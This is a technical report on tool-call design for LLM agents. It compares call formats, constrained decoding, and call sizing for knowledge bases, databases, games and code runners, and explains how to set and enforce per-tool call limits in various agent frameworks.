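The worst problem in Kutschka and Geiger's study was with parallel calls. When models had to write their calls in TOON or TRON, accuracy on BFCL's parallel tasks dropped to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. The models had learned to write parallel calls in JSON, and one prompt with an explanation and an example was not enough to transfer that skill to the new notations. In pilot runs, models went back to JSON whenever a labelled field such as "Action Input:" introduced the call.

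Even in JSON, there can be a practical limit to how many calls a model writes in one output. Patel and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 for increasing numbers of lookups. In JSON, it wrote every call when the task needed up to 70, but at 72 it did so in only 75% of the tasks, and at 100 in none. With Python it managed all 100, since a loop over 100 names is hardly longer than a loop over ten. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100 in JSON without trouble, so the limit depends on the model rather than on JSON itself. Code also used fewer tokens than JSON above about 26 calls, with 3,535 against 5,097 at 48 calls. Below 26, code used more tokens because its instructions were longer.

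Chains are different because each call depends on the result of an earlier one. With ordinary JSON calls, each step takes another turn. A script can store the first result in a variable and pass it to the next function in the same turn. Patel and colleagues report that code beat JSON by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls, but this is weak evidence because only between 10 and 17 of the 52 chain tasks were that long. Across all 52, code matched or beat JSON for only seven of the 14 models, and its average was lower, at 85.3% against 87.9%. Without GPT-4.1, which had the line-break problem, code is ahead by less than two points.

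The tools in this test also only returned their own arguments. In one task the model had to find the circumference of a circle of radius 7 and pass it to a second tool. The published script calls the first tool, ignores the reply, calculates $2\pi \times 7$ itself and passes on the result. This works for geometry, but a script would need the tool's reply to get something like a customer's address. The clearer benefit of code was speed, as 13 of the 14 models finished chain tasks faster with it, most of them in about half the time.

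JSON can also express chains of calls if the harness supports placeholders. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to number its calls and to write `API_RESPONSE_0` wherever a later call needs the result of the first. When asked to list cars at nearby dealers, the model writes three calls at once to get the user's location, the dealers there and their cars. The harness runs them in order and fills in each result. This format handles fixed sequences without a code runner, but unlike a script, it can't express loops or conditions.

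### Room to reason before a call

A model works through a problem by writing, so a format that allows only the call can prevent it from working out the call's arguments. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) measured this by having GPT-4o-mini answer 100 competition mathematics problems in four ways.

| Form of the answer | Correct | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with reasoning | 60% | 752 |
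| The provider's JSON mode, no fixed fields | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with many required fields | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

A *forced* call setting requires the model to call a tool in its next output. Under this setting, the model wrote only the arguments, so it had to state the answer before doing any of the working. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini used the tool for only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o showed the same effect without any tools, scoring 17% when the JSON had only an answer field and 59% when it also had a reasoning field.

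The long JSON form lowered some models' scores for other reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, but nearly half of its responses hit the token limit, and quadrupling the limit brought it back to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit and still lost 28 points on average over three runs, so for this model the form itself seems to have interfered with the mathematics. Asking the models to solve the problem first and fill in the form afterwards recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the form.

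These problems are a harsh test for tool use because the model must solve a hard problem to fill in the call's argument. Choosing a search query or copying an order number takes much less reasoning, and Fan found no significant effect of format on easy school mathematics. Developers can still use JSON, but they should let the model write text before the call or use a model that reasons in a separate channel, and they should be careful with forced calls when the arguments need calculation.

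Johnson and colleagues also report a large effect of format, in a different setting. Their model writes its reasoning, then marks every tool on the list yes or no. A parser runs the selected tools, and a separate model call writes the reply to the user. They compared this method with each provider's own structured calls on 32 customer service and mental health messages, using ten models and 6,400 trials. Accuracy was 69.1% with structured calls and 87.5% with their method. The gain was 26.1 points for open models and 10.6 for closed ones.

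The notation was only one of several changes. Selecting tools also became a separate step from answering the user, and the list made the model consider every tool each time. Either of these could explain much of the gain, and both are possible with JSON. The study used only seven or eight tools, none of which took arguments. With ComplexMCP's tools, the model would have to write more than 300 lines before every action. Johnson and colleagues' format is a reasonable choice for a short menu of simple actions, particularly with a model that handles structured calls badly, but the study did not test tools that take a date or a query.

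### Constrained decoding

*Constrained decoding* is another name for constrained generation, the remedy for malformed calls in which the server blocks every token that a grammar or schema does not allow. Let $A_t$ be the set of allowed tokens at step $t$. The server sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

$$q(y_t) = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in A_t} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})} \quad \text{for } y_t \in A_t$$

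Here $p_\theta$ is the model's own probability for a token, as in the text-generation formula at the start of the report, and $q$ is the probability the server uses instead.

The method also prevents unknown tool names and values outside a fixed list, but it can turn a visible error into a hidden one. Suppose Maria asks for her returned orders, and the model is filling in the `status` argument of `find_orders`. Assume each status is one token. The model gives "returned" a probability of 0.90, "cancelled" 0.06, "delivered" 0.03, and "open" and "shipped" 0.01 together. The schema doesn't include "returned", so the server removes it and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.10. "Cancelled" now has a probability of 0.60, and Maria will probably get a list of cancelled orders. Without the constraint, the harness would have rejected "returned" with an error naming the four valid values,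 and the model could have left out the argument and looked through the full list.

Evidence on how constrained decoding affects accuracy is limited. Fan did not test it, but cites work by Ray in which strict enforcement made every output valid and lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points. Fan also cites a method called CRANE, whose grammar lets the model reason freely and preserves its ability to solve problems. Both results fit the pattern with forced calls. The constraint should begin where the call begins, after the model has finished reasoning. A fixed list of values should cover everything users are likely to ask for.

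### Why the studies disagree

Most models did better with code than with JSON in Patel and colleagues' tests, and plain language beat JSON in Johnson and colleagues'. Kulkarni and colleagues, however, found that JSON did best overall when they trained Qwen3-8B with their reward method and compared three call formats on BFCL. JSON scored 68.9%, XML 66.1%, and a bare list of Python-like function calls 63.8%. On the tasks that check syntax most directly, JSON scored 85.9% and the function calls 68.0%, but both scored 39% on conversations of several turns.

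Model strength explains part of the disagreement, since Sonnet 4.6 handled Fan's long JSON form and GPT-4o-mini did not. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5-nano writes working scripts and the newer GPT-5.4-mini doesn't. It also doesn't explain the results for Kimi K2, which in Johnson and colleagues' tests selected the right tools 40% of the time with structured calls and 90% of the time with the yes/no list. The 90% score shows that Kimi K2 understood the requests, so its trouble must come from the structured interface or the provider's implementation of it.

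Familiarity with the format explains more of the results. Qwen3 models had already learned JSON calls before Kulkarni and colleagues began their own training, which gave JSON an advantage. Most of the models Patel and colleagues tested had been trained on a great deal of Python, and a real interpreter ran the code they wrote. The models in Kutschka and Geiger's study had probably been trained on little or no TOON and TRON, and did worst when they had to write them. Training can reduce such gaps, as XML finished within three points of JSON in Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison. Familiarity doesn't explain why Mistral-Small-24B gained 17 points on one set of tasks when its definitions were in TRON, though its score with JSON had been only 8%. Kutschka and Geiger suggest, but did not test, that the shorter definitions left less clutter for the model to process.

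How much the format matters depends on the task. A single call with simple arguments is easy in any notation the model knows. Code suits long loops, and formats with room for reasoning suit arguments that need calculation. A yes/no list is practical only when there are few tools. No study here varied the training format, the strength of the model and the task separately, so testing formats on their own tasks is still the best guide for developers.

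### A procedure for choosing

1. Write the specification in full, with all the parts shown for `find_orders`. Then give it to a colleague who doesn't know the tool, together with ten user requests, and ask for the calls. Anything the colleague has to ask about is missing from the text.
2. Start with the call format the model learned in training. For a hosted model this is the provider's structured interface, and for an open model it is the format in the chat template. Print the finished prompt where possible and check that every field is there.
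3. Let the model reason before it calls. Keep calls optional unless the arguments are trivial, and set the token limit high enough for both the reasoning and the call.
4. Turn on constrained decoding for the call itself if the server offers it. Check every fixed list of values for missing cases.
5. Load all the tools if the cost is acceptable. If it isn't, try retrieval on at least 50 real tasks, and load tools that depend on one another together.
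6. Add a code runner if tasks regularly need dozens of similar calls or long chains. First check that the model can write a script of several lines with awkward quotation marks, and make sure the harness still sees each call made inside the script, because the limits have to apply to those calls too.
7. If structured calls keep failing and the tools are few and take no arguments, try the yes/no list.
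8. Consider a compact notation for definitions and results only after the agent works. Keep the calls in the familiar format, and compare tokens per solved task.

At each step, the developer should record four rates separately: how often the call parses, how often it names the right tool, how often its arguments are right, and how often the agent completes the task. A format change that raises only the first rate has fixed only the syntax. If the first three rates are high and the last is low, the format is probably fine, and the developer should look at what the tools return.

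## Designing calls for knowledge bases, databases, games and code runners

A tool like `find_orders` does one small job, which its developer chose in advance. When a tool accepts a query or a program, the model decides how much a single call does. For example, it can take one step through a graph or run a complete query, and it can look up one customer or write a script that looks up hundreds. The size of a call determines how soon the model sees the effects of a mistake and how much harm the mistake can do before then.

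The design of a call also depends on whether it changes anything. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that act, for example by sending an email or placing an order, from tools that return information. A *state-changing* tool alters its environment, while a *read-only* tool does not. Searching a knowledge base is usually read-only, every move in a game changes the state, and databases and code runners allow both. Read-only tools still need some protection, because an outsider can reconstruct much of the data behind one by asking the agent many ordinary questions.

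### Knowledge bases

A knowledge base stores facts as links between entities. One link might connect Hurricane Dolly to its storm category, and others connect that category to the cyclones in it. The usual query language is SPARQL, which can follow several links and sort the results in a single query. But the query must contain the exact name of each relation it follows, and a name such as `meteorology.tropical_cyclone_category.tropical_cyclones` is hard to guess.

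In *LifelongAgentBench*, a test of whether agents learn from earlier tasks, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) replaced full graph queries with seven small actions. They argue that an agent starts out knowing nothing about the graph's structure, and that a prompt describing all of it would be so long that the model might overlook important details. `get_relations` lists the links out of an entity, and `get_neighbors` follows one of them. `intersection` keeps the entities that two sets share, and `count` gives the size of a set. `get_attributes` lists properties such as dates, and `argmax` and `argmin` pick the entities with the highest or lowest value of a property.

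One test question asks which cyclone in the same category as Hurricane Dolly formed most recently. The reference solution uses six calls, shown here with shortened relation names.

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. `get_relations(Dolly)` | A list that includes `category` |
| 2. `get_neighbors(Dolly, category)` | `#0`, Dolly's category |
| 3. `get_relations(#0)` | A list that includes `tropical_cyclones` |
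| 4. `get_neighbors(#0, tropical_cyclones)` | `#1`, the cyclones in that category |
| 5. `get_attributes(#1)` | A list that includes `formed` |
| 6. `argmax(#1, formed)` | `#2`, the most recent one |

Results such as `#1` are variables that each stand for a set of entities. The harness stores the query that produced each set, so even a very large set takes up only a few characters in the model's input.

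The same question as one SPARQL query, again with shortened names, looks like this:

```
SELECT ?cyclone WHERE {
  Dolly     category           ?cat .
  ?cat      tropical_cyclones  ?cyclone .
  ?cyclone  formed             ?date .
} ORDER BY DESC(?date) LIMIT 1
```

One call now replaces six, provided the model knows the three relation names. Half of the original calls (1, 3 and 5 in the table) only looked up those names. The two versions can also return different results, because `argmax` keeps every cyclone that shares the latest date, while `LIMIT 1` keeps only one.

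In *KnowCoder-A1*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took an approach in between. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write SPARQL and gave it two search tools. `SearchTypes` finds the name of a type, such as university. `SearchGraphPatterns` takes the beginning of a query and returns up to ten paths of one or two links around its variable, ranked by how well they fit a short description. A third tool, `ExecuteSPARQL`, runs a query. The model makes one call per turn and receives error messages like any other result. For the cyclone question, it could find both links with one search and the date attribute with a second, then run the query as its third call.

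A published run shows how that number can grow. The question was who plays London Tipton in *The Suite Life on Deck*.

1. A search around the character returned, among other paths, one that leads through a performance to the actor Brenda Song.
2. A query for the actor who played this character in this show returned an empty list.
3. A search around the show returned paths through award nominations.
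4. A query along one of those paths returned another empty list.
5. A query for anyone who had played London Tipton, without mentioning the show, returned Brenda Song.

With Zheng and colleagues' actions, following the path in the fifth query would take four calls: list the character's relations, follow one to her performances, list the relations of those, and follow one to the actor. Full queries took more calls here than these steps would have. The second query probably failed because it linked a television series through a relation meant for films. The harness returned an empty list, as it would have if nobody had played the part.

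This is the typical failure with knowledge bases. The query is valid but follows a path that doesn't exist for these entities, and the empty result looks the same as it would if the fact were missing. The model can also make the query too broad. The fifth query returned the right name, but if another actor had played London Tipton elsewhere, it would have returned both. A developer can make such failures visible by having the tool report how many entities still match after each line of the query. In the second query, the number would have dropped to zero at the line about the show.

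A related failure is an invented relation name. Chen and colleagues count a call as a hallucination if it contains a relation or type that no earlier result included. A harness can make the same check and add a warning to the result, but it should not reject the call, because the name may be a valid one that the model learned in training. When Chen and colleagues subtracted points during training for hallucinated calls and for queries that ran into the 300-second time limit, the score on the GrailQA question set fell from 80.5 to 73.0.

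When a tool returns only a variable, the model can't see what the variable contains and may miss a wrong result. Another of Chen and colleagues' questions asked which of the colleges Charles Drew attended was founded most recently. The first query returned Dunbar High School. The model wrote that this was not a college, searched for the right type, added it to the query and got McGill University's Faculty of Medicine. If the tool had returned only `#2`, the model would not have noticed the error. Tools should therefore return each variable with its size and a few sample members.

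Neither paper compares the two interfaces using the same model and questions. Zheng and colleagues tested small open models. Without worked examples in the prompt, about half of the runs succeeded on questions that needed two to four actions, and at most 16% on questions that needed five or more. With 16 earlier solutions in the prompt, the success rate rose to 72–84% on two to four actions and 44% on five, but stayed below 20% on longer questions. Those models are long out of date, and longer questions are harder in any interface. Chen and colleagues' model averaged 3.9 outputs per question on WebQSP, where answers are at most two links away, and 5.0 on CWQ, where they can be four links away. For an agent built on a current model, the sensible default is one tool that searches for relation names and another that runs complete queries. Small steps suit a weak model, or a graph so large that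 some complete queries could run for minutes.

### Databases

To write SQL for a relational database, the model needs the names of the tables and columns. Zheng and colleagues made this easy by giving each task a single table and listing its columns in the prompt. A company's database may have hundreds of tables, so the agent needs a call such as `describe_table(orders)`. The result should include each column's type and a few example values. A shipped order might have the status `shipped`, `SHIPPED` or `3`, and without examples the model may search for the wrong value and get another misleading empty list.

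Zheng and colleagues' database test allows one SQL statement per turn and ends a task after three turns. In one task, the agent had to give a 15% raise to security staff who had worked more than 30 hours and earned less than the average for their role. The calls and results follow, lightly rewritten with shorter names.

```
SELECT AVG(rate) FROM shifts WHERE role = 'Security';
    result: [(20.5,)]

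SELECT * FROM shifts
  WHERE rate < 20.5 AND hours > 30 AND role = 'Security';
    result: five rows

UPDATE shifts SET rate = rate * 1.15
  WHERE rate < 20.5 AND hours > 30 AND role = 'Security';
    result: []
```

The empty list after the update means only that the statement ran without an error. The statement would have returned the same list if it had changed no rows or every row. The model next tried to recalculate the average to confirm the update, but it had used its three turns, so the run ended without a final answer and counted as a failure. A result such as `{"rows_changed": 5}` would have made the fourth call unnecessary, since the model had just seen the five rows.

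One statement could also have done the whole job:

```
UPDATE shifts SET rate = rate * 1.15
WHERE role = 'Security' AND hours > 30
  AND rate < (SELECT a FROM
      (SELECT AVG(rate) AS a FROM shifts
       WHERE role = 'Security') AS t);
```

This saves two turns, but the model commits to the change before seeing whom it affects. Repeating either version is also unsafe. Suppose the connection drops after the first update, and the model gets no result and sends the statement again. The two lowest-paid of the five still earn less than 20.5 after their first raise, so they get a second. A statement that sets a rate to a fixed number is safe to repeat. For other changes, the harness can give each call an identifier and block any call whose identifier has already run.

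Error messages are among the most useful things a database returns. In another task, the agent had to delete up to 100 packages that were either long lost or lighter than 5 kilograms. Its first statement put a `LIMIT` inside a subquery, and MySQL returned an error saying that this version doesn't support that combination. The model immediately switched to a temporary table. If the harness had returned only "query failed", the model would have had to guess what was wrong.

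Zheng and colleagues call the corrected statement logically correct, but its limit of 100 applied only to the light packages, so it would also have deleted every long-lost package. MySQL would have reported no error, because the SQL was valid. Database calls typically go wrong this way, with a statement that runs without error but does something slightly different from the request. A `LIMIT` at the end of the `DELETE`, which MySQL accepts, would have capped the total.

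A developer can't rely on the model to notice this, so the harness should enforce the limit. The harness can run each statement inside a transaction, check how many rows changed, and undo everything if the number is too high. This does not work for `DROP TABLE` or `TRUNCATE` in MySQL, which commit immediately, so the agent's database account should not have permission to use them.

Reads need a row limit too, because `SELECT * FROM orders` could return a million rows. If the limit is 50, the harness can fetch 51. If it gets all 51, it returns the first 50 with a note that there are more, and the model can narrow the query or request a total instead. The result should also include column names. Zheng and colleagues' harness leaves them out, so the model has to keep track of the column order itself.

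Offering reading and writing as two tools with separate database accounts is safest. A filter that accepts only statements beginning with `SELECT` can still let through a call to a stored function that changes data. Denying the reading account permission to write or to run such functions prevents this.

### Games

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, built a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The tool for acting is `play`, and a call looks like this:

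```
play("ACTION6", x=31, y=12)
    result: the final image, the number of images in between,
            and the actions now available
```

`ACTION6` clicks at the given position. Each call makes one move, and the harness accepts the next only after returning the result of the last, so the model always receives the current state of the game before it moves again. This suits a game with unknown rules, because every move is also an experiment. The prompt tells the model to write down what it expects before each move and to describe what changed afterwards.

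The other tools don't change the game. `inspect` retrieves earlier images and enlarges parts of them, `read_pixels` gives exact colours, and `history` lists past moves. The model also keeps two files of notes, one about the game in general and one about the current level, and the tools for writing notes change only those files. A single `inspect` call can retrieve several images. In one game, after the board had reset, the model used one call to fetch four images from the previous 22 turns and reconstructed the map from them.

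The scoring rewards this division of labour. If a first-time human player needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that uses twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit, but looking at old images doesn't reduce its credit. Claude Opus 5.0 completed all 25 public games in this harness with 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for people. Han and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, adding the tools one by one. The stored images and `inspect` raised the overall score from 70.05 to 94.10, and `read_pixels` raised it to 99.00, although neither tool can make a move. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the public games may have been in the models' training data, but that would apply with and without the extra tools.

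The number of moves is a poor guide to token use. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 365 moves and 30.7 million tokens per game, or roughly 84,000 tokens per move.

The typical failure in a game is a confident plan based on a wrong rule. For example, the model may wrongly predict that a switch opens a door, and get a block permanently stuck in a corner before the error becomes clear. ARC-AGI-3 has a `RESET` action, but it restarts the whole level rather than undoing one move. Outside games, there is often no reset at all. Zheng and colleagues criticise a method in which web agents repeatedly reset a test website mid-task to try different paths, because real websites can't be reset this way and actions on them are often irreversible.

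One move per call is slow when the rules are known. In that case, a developer could add a tool that takes a list of moves and the expected result of each, and stops when a result differs from the expected one. Han and colleagues did not test longer sequences, so the gain is uncertain. For a real-time game, the developer also has to decide what happens while the model is thinking. AI GameStore, another set of games Han and colleagues used, pauses the game and requires one decision per second of game time.

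### Code runners

A code runner executes programs that the model writes, so it is the most flexible of the four environments and the hardest to limit. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple generated 64 simulated apps to train agents that work entirely through code. In each turn, the model writes one block of Python that calls the tools as ordinary functions.

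Suppose the shop from the earlier examples wants to find old open orders from customers in Porto. The model could write:

```
late = []
for c in list_customers(city="Porto"):
    for o in find_orders(customer_id=c["customer_id"], status="open"):
        if o["placed_on"] < "2026-11-01":
            late.append(o["order_id"])
print(len(late), late[:5])

    result: 37 [8102, 8117, 8126, 8140, 8159]
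```

With 120 customers in Porto, this block makes 121 nested calls, and the model reads one short line. If the model made the same lookups as separate calls, its input would include 120 lists of orders. But if the model replaces the `append` line with `cancel_order(o["order_id"])`, a script of the same length cancels 37 orders. That number can't be determined from the script alone because it depends on what the database contains. Functions that can change data are also common, making up 6,266 of the 10,472 functions in Szot and colleagues' apps.

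A loop that stops halfway is the most dangerous failure. Suppose an error interrupts a script at the 20th of the 37 refunds. The first 19 customers already have their money, so if the model fixes the error and reruns the script from the start, it refunds them twice. Szot and colleagues' harness returns the error message to the model and lets it continue, which helps after a failed search but doesn't undo a refund. They also prompt the model to follow good habits that the harness doesn't enforce: writing small pieces of code, reading a function's documentation before calling it, and making sure everything works before any irreversible change.

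Another common failure is too much output. In a Linux task from Zheng and colleagues' test, the agent had to save the contents of two directories to a log file. It used `find /`, which lists every file on the machine, and a command that also prints whatever it saves. The output ran to more than 4 million characters, exceeded the model's input limit and ended the run. Szot and colleagues cut output after 2,048 tokens and mark the cut with `[truncated]`. This loses little because variables persist between turns. If the model prints too much of `late`, it can print a different part in the next turn without repeating the searches.

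The harness counts every turn toward the model's limit of 32 steps, including turns where the model writes no readable block of code and receives a format error. The run fails if the model doesn't call `complete_task` before the steps run out, even if the database is already in the right state.

In the simulated apps, functions can reach the data only by creating, reading, updating or deleting a record, and the database logs each of these operations. Szot and colleagues use the log to check whether a task succeeded. The same design would be useful in real apps, because a developer could set a limit at the database that counts every deletion, whether a hundred of them came from one script or from a hundred separate calls.

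### Limits inside a call

A powerful call needs its own limits on time, output and search effort. The result must show when a limit was reached, or the model will treat a partial result as complete. In the Porto script, for example, `find_orders` returns at most 20 orders, newest first. If a customer has 30 open orders, the script misses the ten oldest, which are the ones it is meant to find.

*PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) shows a better way to report such limits. Its tool runs Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules, and a query returns what follows from them. One query can replace a long chain of reasoning. GPT-4.1 solved 76.2% of 400 logic puzzles by itself, and all of them when it translated each puzzle into Prolog and used the tool to draw the conclusions.

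A query to a program about flight connections could look like this:

```
run_goal(goal="reachable(lisbon, City)", max_answers=10)
    result: {"outcome": "success", "answers": [ten cities],
             "truncated": true}
```

Here `truncated` means there are more than ten cities, and the model can ask again with `max_answers=100`. By default, a query also stops after 30 seconds, with the outcome `timeout`, or at a search depth of 1,000,000, with the outcome `depth_exceeded`. Search depth is how long a chain of rules can get. If a query reaches the depth limit, the tool still returns the answers it has found.

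The separate outcomes matter because Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false. If the tool reported a search that stopped too early as an ordinary `failure`, the agent would tell the user that no connection exists, even though one might.

Letting the model raise a limit is risky because some searches never end. Under Prolog's usual treatment of negation, 15 of the 400 puzzles would never finish, whatever the limit. The harness should therefore cap how far the model can raise the limit above the default. It is still unclear how well models use this kind of feedback, because every translation in Mensfelt and colleagues' tests worked at the first attempt, leaving the agents little to repair. The tool also allows queries with side effects by default, and Mensfelt and colleagues warn that its sandbox is not a security boundary. A developer should change that default and run the tool in an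 isolated container.

### How much one call should do

A limit of 20 calls allows a different amount of work in each of these environments. In Zheng and colleagues' graph, it is enough for three questions like the one about the cyclone, or for 20 questions if the model writes complete SPARQL queries and knows the relation names. Twenty scripts like the one for Porto make 2,420 lookups. The risk also varies, since a single `DELETE` without a condition empties a table, while 20 moves in a game change the board 20 times.

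How much to allow in one call depends mainly on whether someone can undo it.

| What the call does | How much to allow | What the harness should limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap reads, such as graph paths or old game images | As much as the model can use at once | Rows, running time and length of output |
| Reads that cost money or reveal private data | A batch whose size the harness knows beforehand | Nested calls or records |
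| Changes that the harness can undo, such as SQL in a transaction | One complete step of the task | Rows changed, before making the change final |
| Changes that nobody can undo, such as a payment or an email | One | The next call, until the model has the result |

Within these sizes, a call should end where the next decision depends on its result. In the six calls about the cyclone, the model makes only three such decisions, each time choosing a relation from a list. Following the chosen link and listing the relations at the other end could be one call, because the model decides nothing in between. In ARC-AGI-3, every move can reveal a new rule, so every move needs its own call.

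Some jobs require many irreversible changes, such as refunding 37 orders, and requesting each one separately is tedious. The harness can split such a job into a preview and a confirmation. The first call changes nothing and returns the list of orders, the total amount and an identifier. The second contains only the identifier, and the harness then refunds exactly the orders on that list, once each. The user or a simple rule can check the list between the two calls, which is far easier than checking a loop that issues the refunds.

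A limit on the number of calls restricts the total effect of a run only if the effect of each call is also limited. If an agent can make at most $n$ state-changing calls and each can alter at most $k$ records, the run can alter at most $nk$ records. For example, five calls limited to 20 records each can alter at most 100 records, but without a limit per call they can alter the whole database.

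## Setting and enforcing a limit on each tool

A *per-tool limit* is the largest number of times an agent may call one named tool within a stated span, such as a run. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, give a formal definition. For an agent $\pi$ with $K$ tools, the developer allows at most $b_i$ calls to tool $i$, and the list of these numbers, $\mathbf{b} = (b_1, \dots, b_K)$, is the budget. If $c_i(x; \pi)$ is the number of calls the agent makes to tool $i$ on question $x$, the limit is

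$$c_i(x; \pi) \le b_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, K \text{ and every } x$$

Within this constraint, the developer wants the agent that answers the largest share of questions correctly.

Suppose the shop's agent can call `find_orders` at most five times, `find_customer` three times and `cancel_order` once, so $\mathbf{b} = (5, 3, 1)$. A run with 4, 2 and 1 calls stays within the budget. A run with 1, 0 and 2 calls exceeds it because it calls `cancel_order` twice, even though it makes fewer calls in total. The agent must stay within the budget on every question, not just on average.

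Liu and colleagues distinguish the budget, which the developer sets in advance, from the cost, which depends on what the agent uses. If one call to tool $i$ costs $P_i$, the total is

$$C = c_{\text{token}} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i P_i$$

The limits cap the sum at $\sum b_i P_i$. For example, at Anthropic's price of $10 per 1,000 web searches, a limit of five searches caps search fees at five cents. The limits do not cap the token cost $c_{\text{token}}$. Liu and colleagues still chose to limit calls because calls determine how much outside information an agent can obtain, and it is hard to predict how many tokens a long task needs.

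### What counts as a call

Some settings that look like limits on tool calls limit turns instead. One example is `maxIterations` in TanStack's JavaScript library for AI applications. With `maxIterations(3)`, the model gets three turns and can write many parallel calls in each. TanStack recommends limiting calls with middleware, which is code that runs between the steps of the loop and can check each call before it starts.

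Strands Agents, a Python toolkit, has a `turns` setting in *strands.types.agent* that works the same way. If the limit is three turns and the model requests ten searches in each output, the harness runs 30 searches. Strands checks the limit at the start of each turn, so the last ten searches still run, but the model gets no further turn to use their results.

A limit that counts calls needs a rule for failed calls. Anthropic's `max_uses`, which limits Claude's web searches, counts failed searches, although Anthropic doesn't bill for them. Counting failures prevents a model from retrying a broken call forever, but it also means a short outage can use up the whole limit. If the limit is five and the model tries five times while the search service is down for a minute, it can't search when the service returns. For read-only tools, the harness can reduce this problem by retrying once after a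 temporary error and counting both attempts as one call. It should not do this for a tool like `send_email`, because the email may have been sent even if the call timed out.

When two limits apply at once, it matters whether calls the harness blocks under one limit count towards the other. LangChain's limiter can have one limit for each run and another for the whole conversation. Suppose these are two and six, and the model requests five searches in its first run. The harness runs two and blocks three. In Supermodel Tools' *after_model()*, a copy of the LangChain code from February 2026, the conversation count then rises only to two. If it included the blocked calls, only one search would remain for later runs. The run count rises to five, but this affects only the number in the error messages, since the run had already reached its limit.

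A malformed call might not name a tool, so a per-tool counter can miss it. The harness should count it towards a limit on turns, as Search-R1's loop does.

### Calls from inside a program

Nested calls, which come from a program Claude has written, are the easiest to miss. When the program calls one of the developer's own tools, it pauses, and Anthropic sends the developer's harness an ordinary request block with a `caller` field that identifies the program. The harness can therefore count and refuse nested calls exactly as it does direct ones.

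Here, though, a refusal goes to the program instead of the model. Results of nested calls don't enter the model's context, and Anthropic doesn't allow the harness to add a text message next to them. For example, the Porto script looks up the open orders of 120 customers. If `find_orders` is limited to five calls, the harness refuses the sixth. If the script catches the error and continues, it may print "2 old orders" after checking only five customers, and the model will report that number as complete. Developers who run the code themselves should make a refused call raise an exception that stops the script, so that the model sees the reason.

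The `max_uses` limit on web search, which runs on Anthropic's servers, is weaker for nested searches, which Claude makes from inside a program that filters the results. Claude has searched this way by default since version `web_search_20260209` of the tool. If the program exceeds `max_uses`, it ends with an error. But a turn can span several requests, for example when Claude also uses the developer's tools, and direct searches from earlier requests count toward the limit while nested ones do not. With `max_uses` set to 5, a turn of four requests could therefore include 20 nested searches but only five direct ones.

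A developer who needs a strict limit can set `allowed_callers` to `["direct"]`, which turns off the filtering, but every search result then enters the model's context in full. If the filtering stays on, setting `response_inclusion` to `"excluded"` removes completed nested searches from the response, so a harness that counts searches by their blocks will undercount them.

OpenAI's Programmatic Tool Calling also uses an `allowed_callers` list, and a program can call a tool only if the tool's list includes programs. Leaving programs off the list for a tool such as `cancel_order` is a simple way to stop them from calling it in a loop. Anthropic writes that on its own platform the list "guides" Claude, so a harness that depends on this rule should also check the `caller` field and refuse calls to that tool from programs.

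### How long the count lasts

The same limit can allow few or many calls, depending on when the count resets. The table compares settings from four suppliers, including Agno, another framework for building agents.

| Setting | What it counts | When the count restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's `max_uses` | Web searches | With a new turn |
| LangChain's `run_limit` | Calls to one named tool, or to all tools | With a new run |
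| LangChain's `thread_limit` | Calls to one named tool, or to all tools | With a new conversation |
| OpenAI's `max_tool_calls` | Calls to all built-in tools together | With a new response |
| Agno's `tool_call_limit` | All tool calls | With a new run |

A limit per run protects against an agent stuck in a loop, but it doesn't cap the total number of calls in a conversation, because each new message from the user starts another run. If the shop's agent can make one refund per run, a customer who sends 30 messages could get 30 refunds. A tool like this needs a limit per conversation, and probably also a limit per customer and per day in the payment system itself, since the customer can open a new conversation.

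Anthropic defines a turn in two ways. For `max_uses`, a request continues the current turn if it resumes a paused one or if its last message contains only tool results. For the token budgets in *Task budgets*, any message with a tool result continues the turn, even if it also contains new text. So if the harness adds text such as "Also check the Dockerfile" alongside a tool result, the search count apparently restarts while the token budget continues. A harness should therefore put reminders inside the result blocks.

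According to OpenAI's API reference page *Cancel a response*, `max_tool_calls` limits the total number of calls to all built-in tools, not the number of calls to each one, and OpenAI ignores any further attempts. In the notation above, it limits the sum of the $c_i$ for those tools to $B$. With a limit of ten, an agent that has web search and file search could therefore make ten web searches and no file searches. The developer's own functions are not built-in tools, so the harness has to count calls to those itself.

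OpenAI's guide to deep research calls this setting the main way to control cost and response time, and says the limit covers calls to MCP servers (outside services connected through a common protocol). The API reference lists those servers separately from built-in tools, so it is unclear whether they count in every kind of request. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that a deep research model often completed more than 100 searches with the setting at 5. This single, unconfirmed report does not establish a fault, but it is a good reason to test the setting. A developer can set the limit to 2, assign a task that needs ten searches, and count the completed calls in the log.

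### Sub-agents and groups of tools

Many agents can delegate part of a task to *sub-agents*, which are model loops with their own prompts and tools. If the main agent and each of four sub-agents may search five times, the run can include 25 searches. If the main agent may also decide how many sub-agents to start, the run has no fixed limit on searches.

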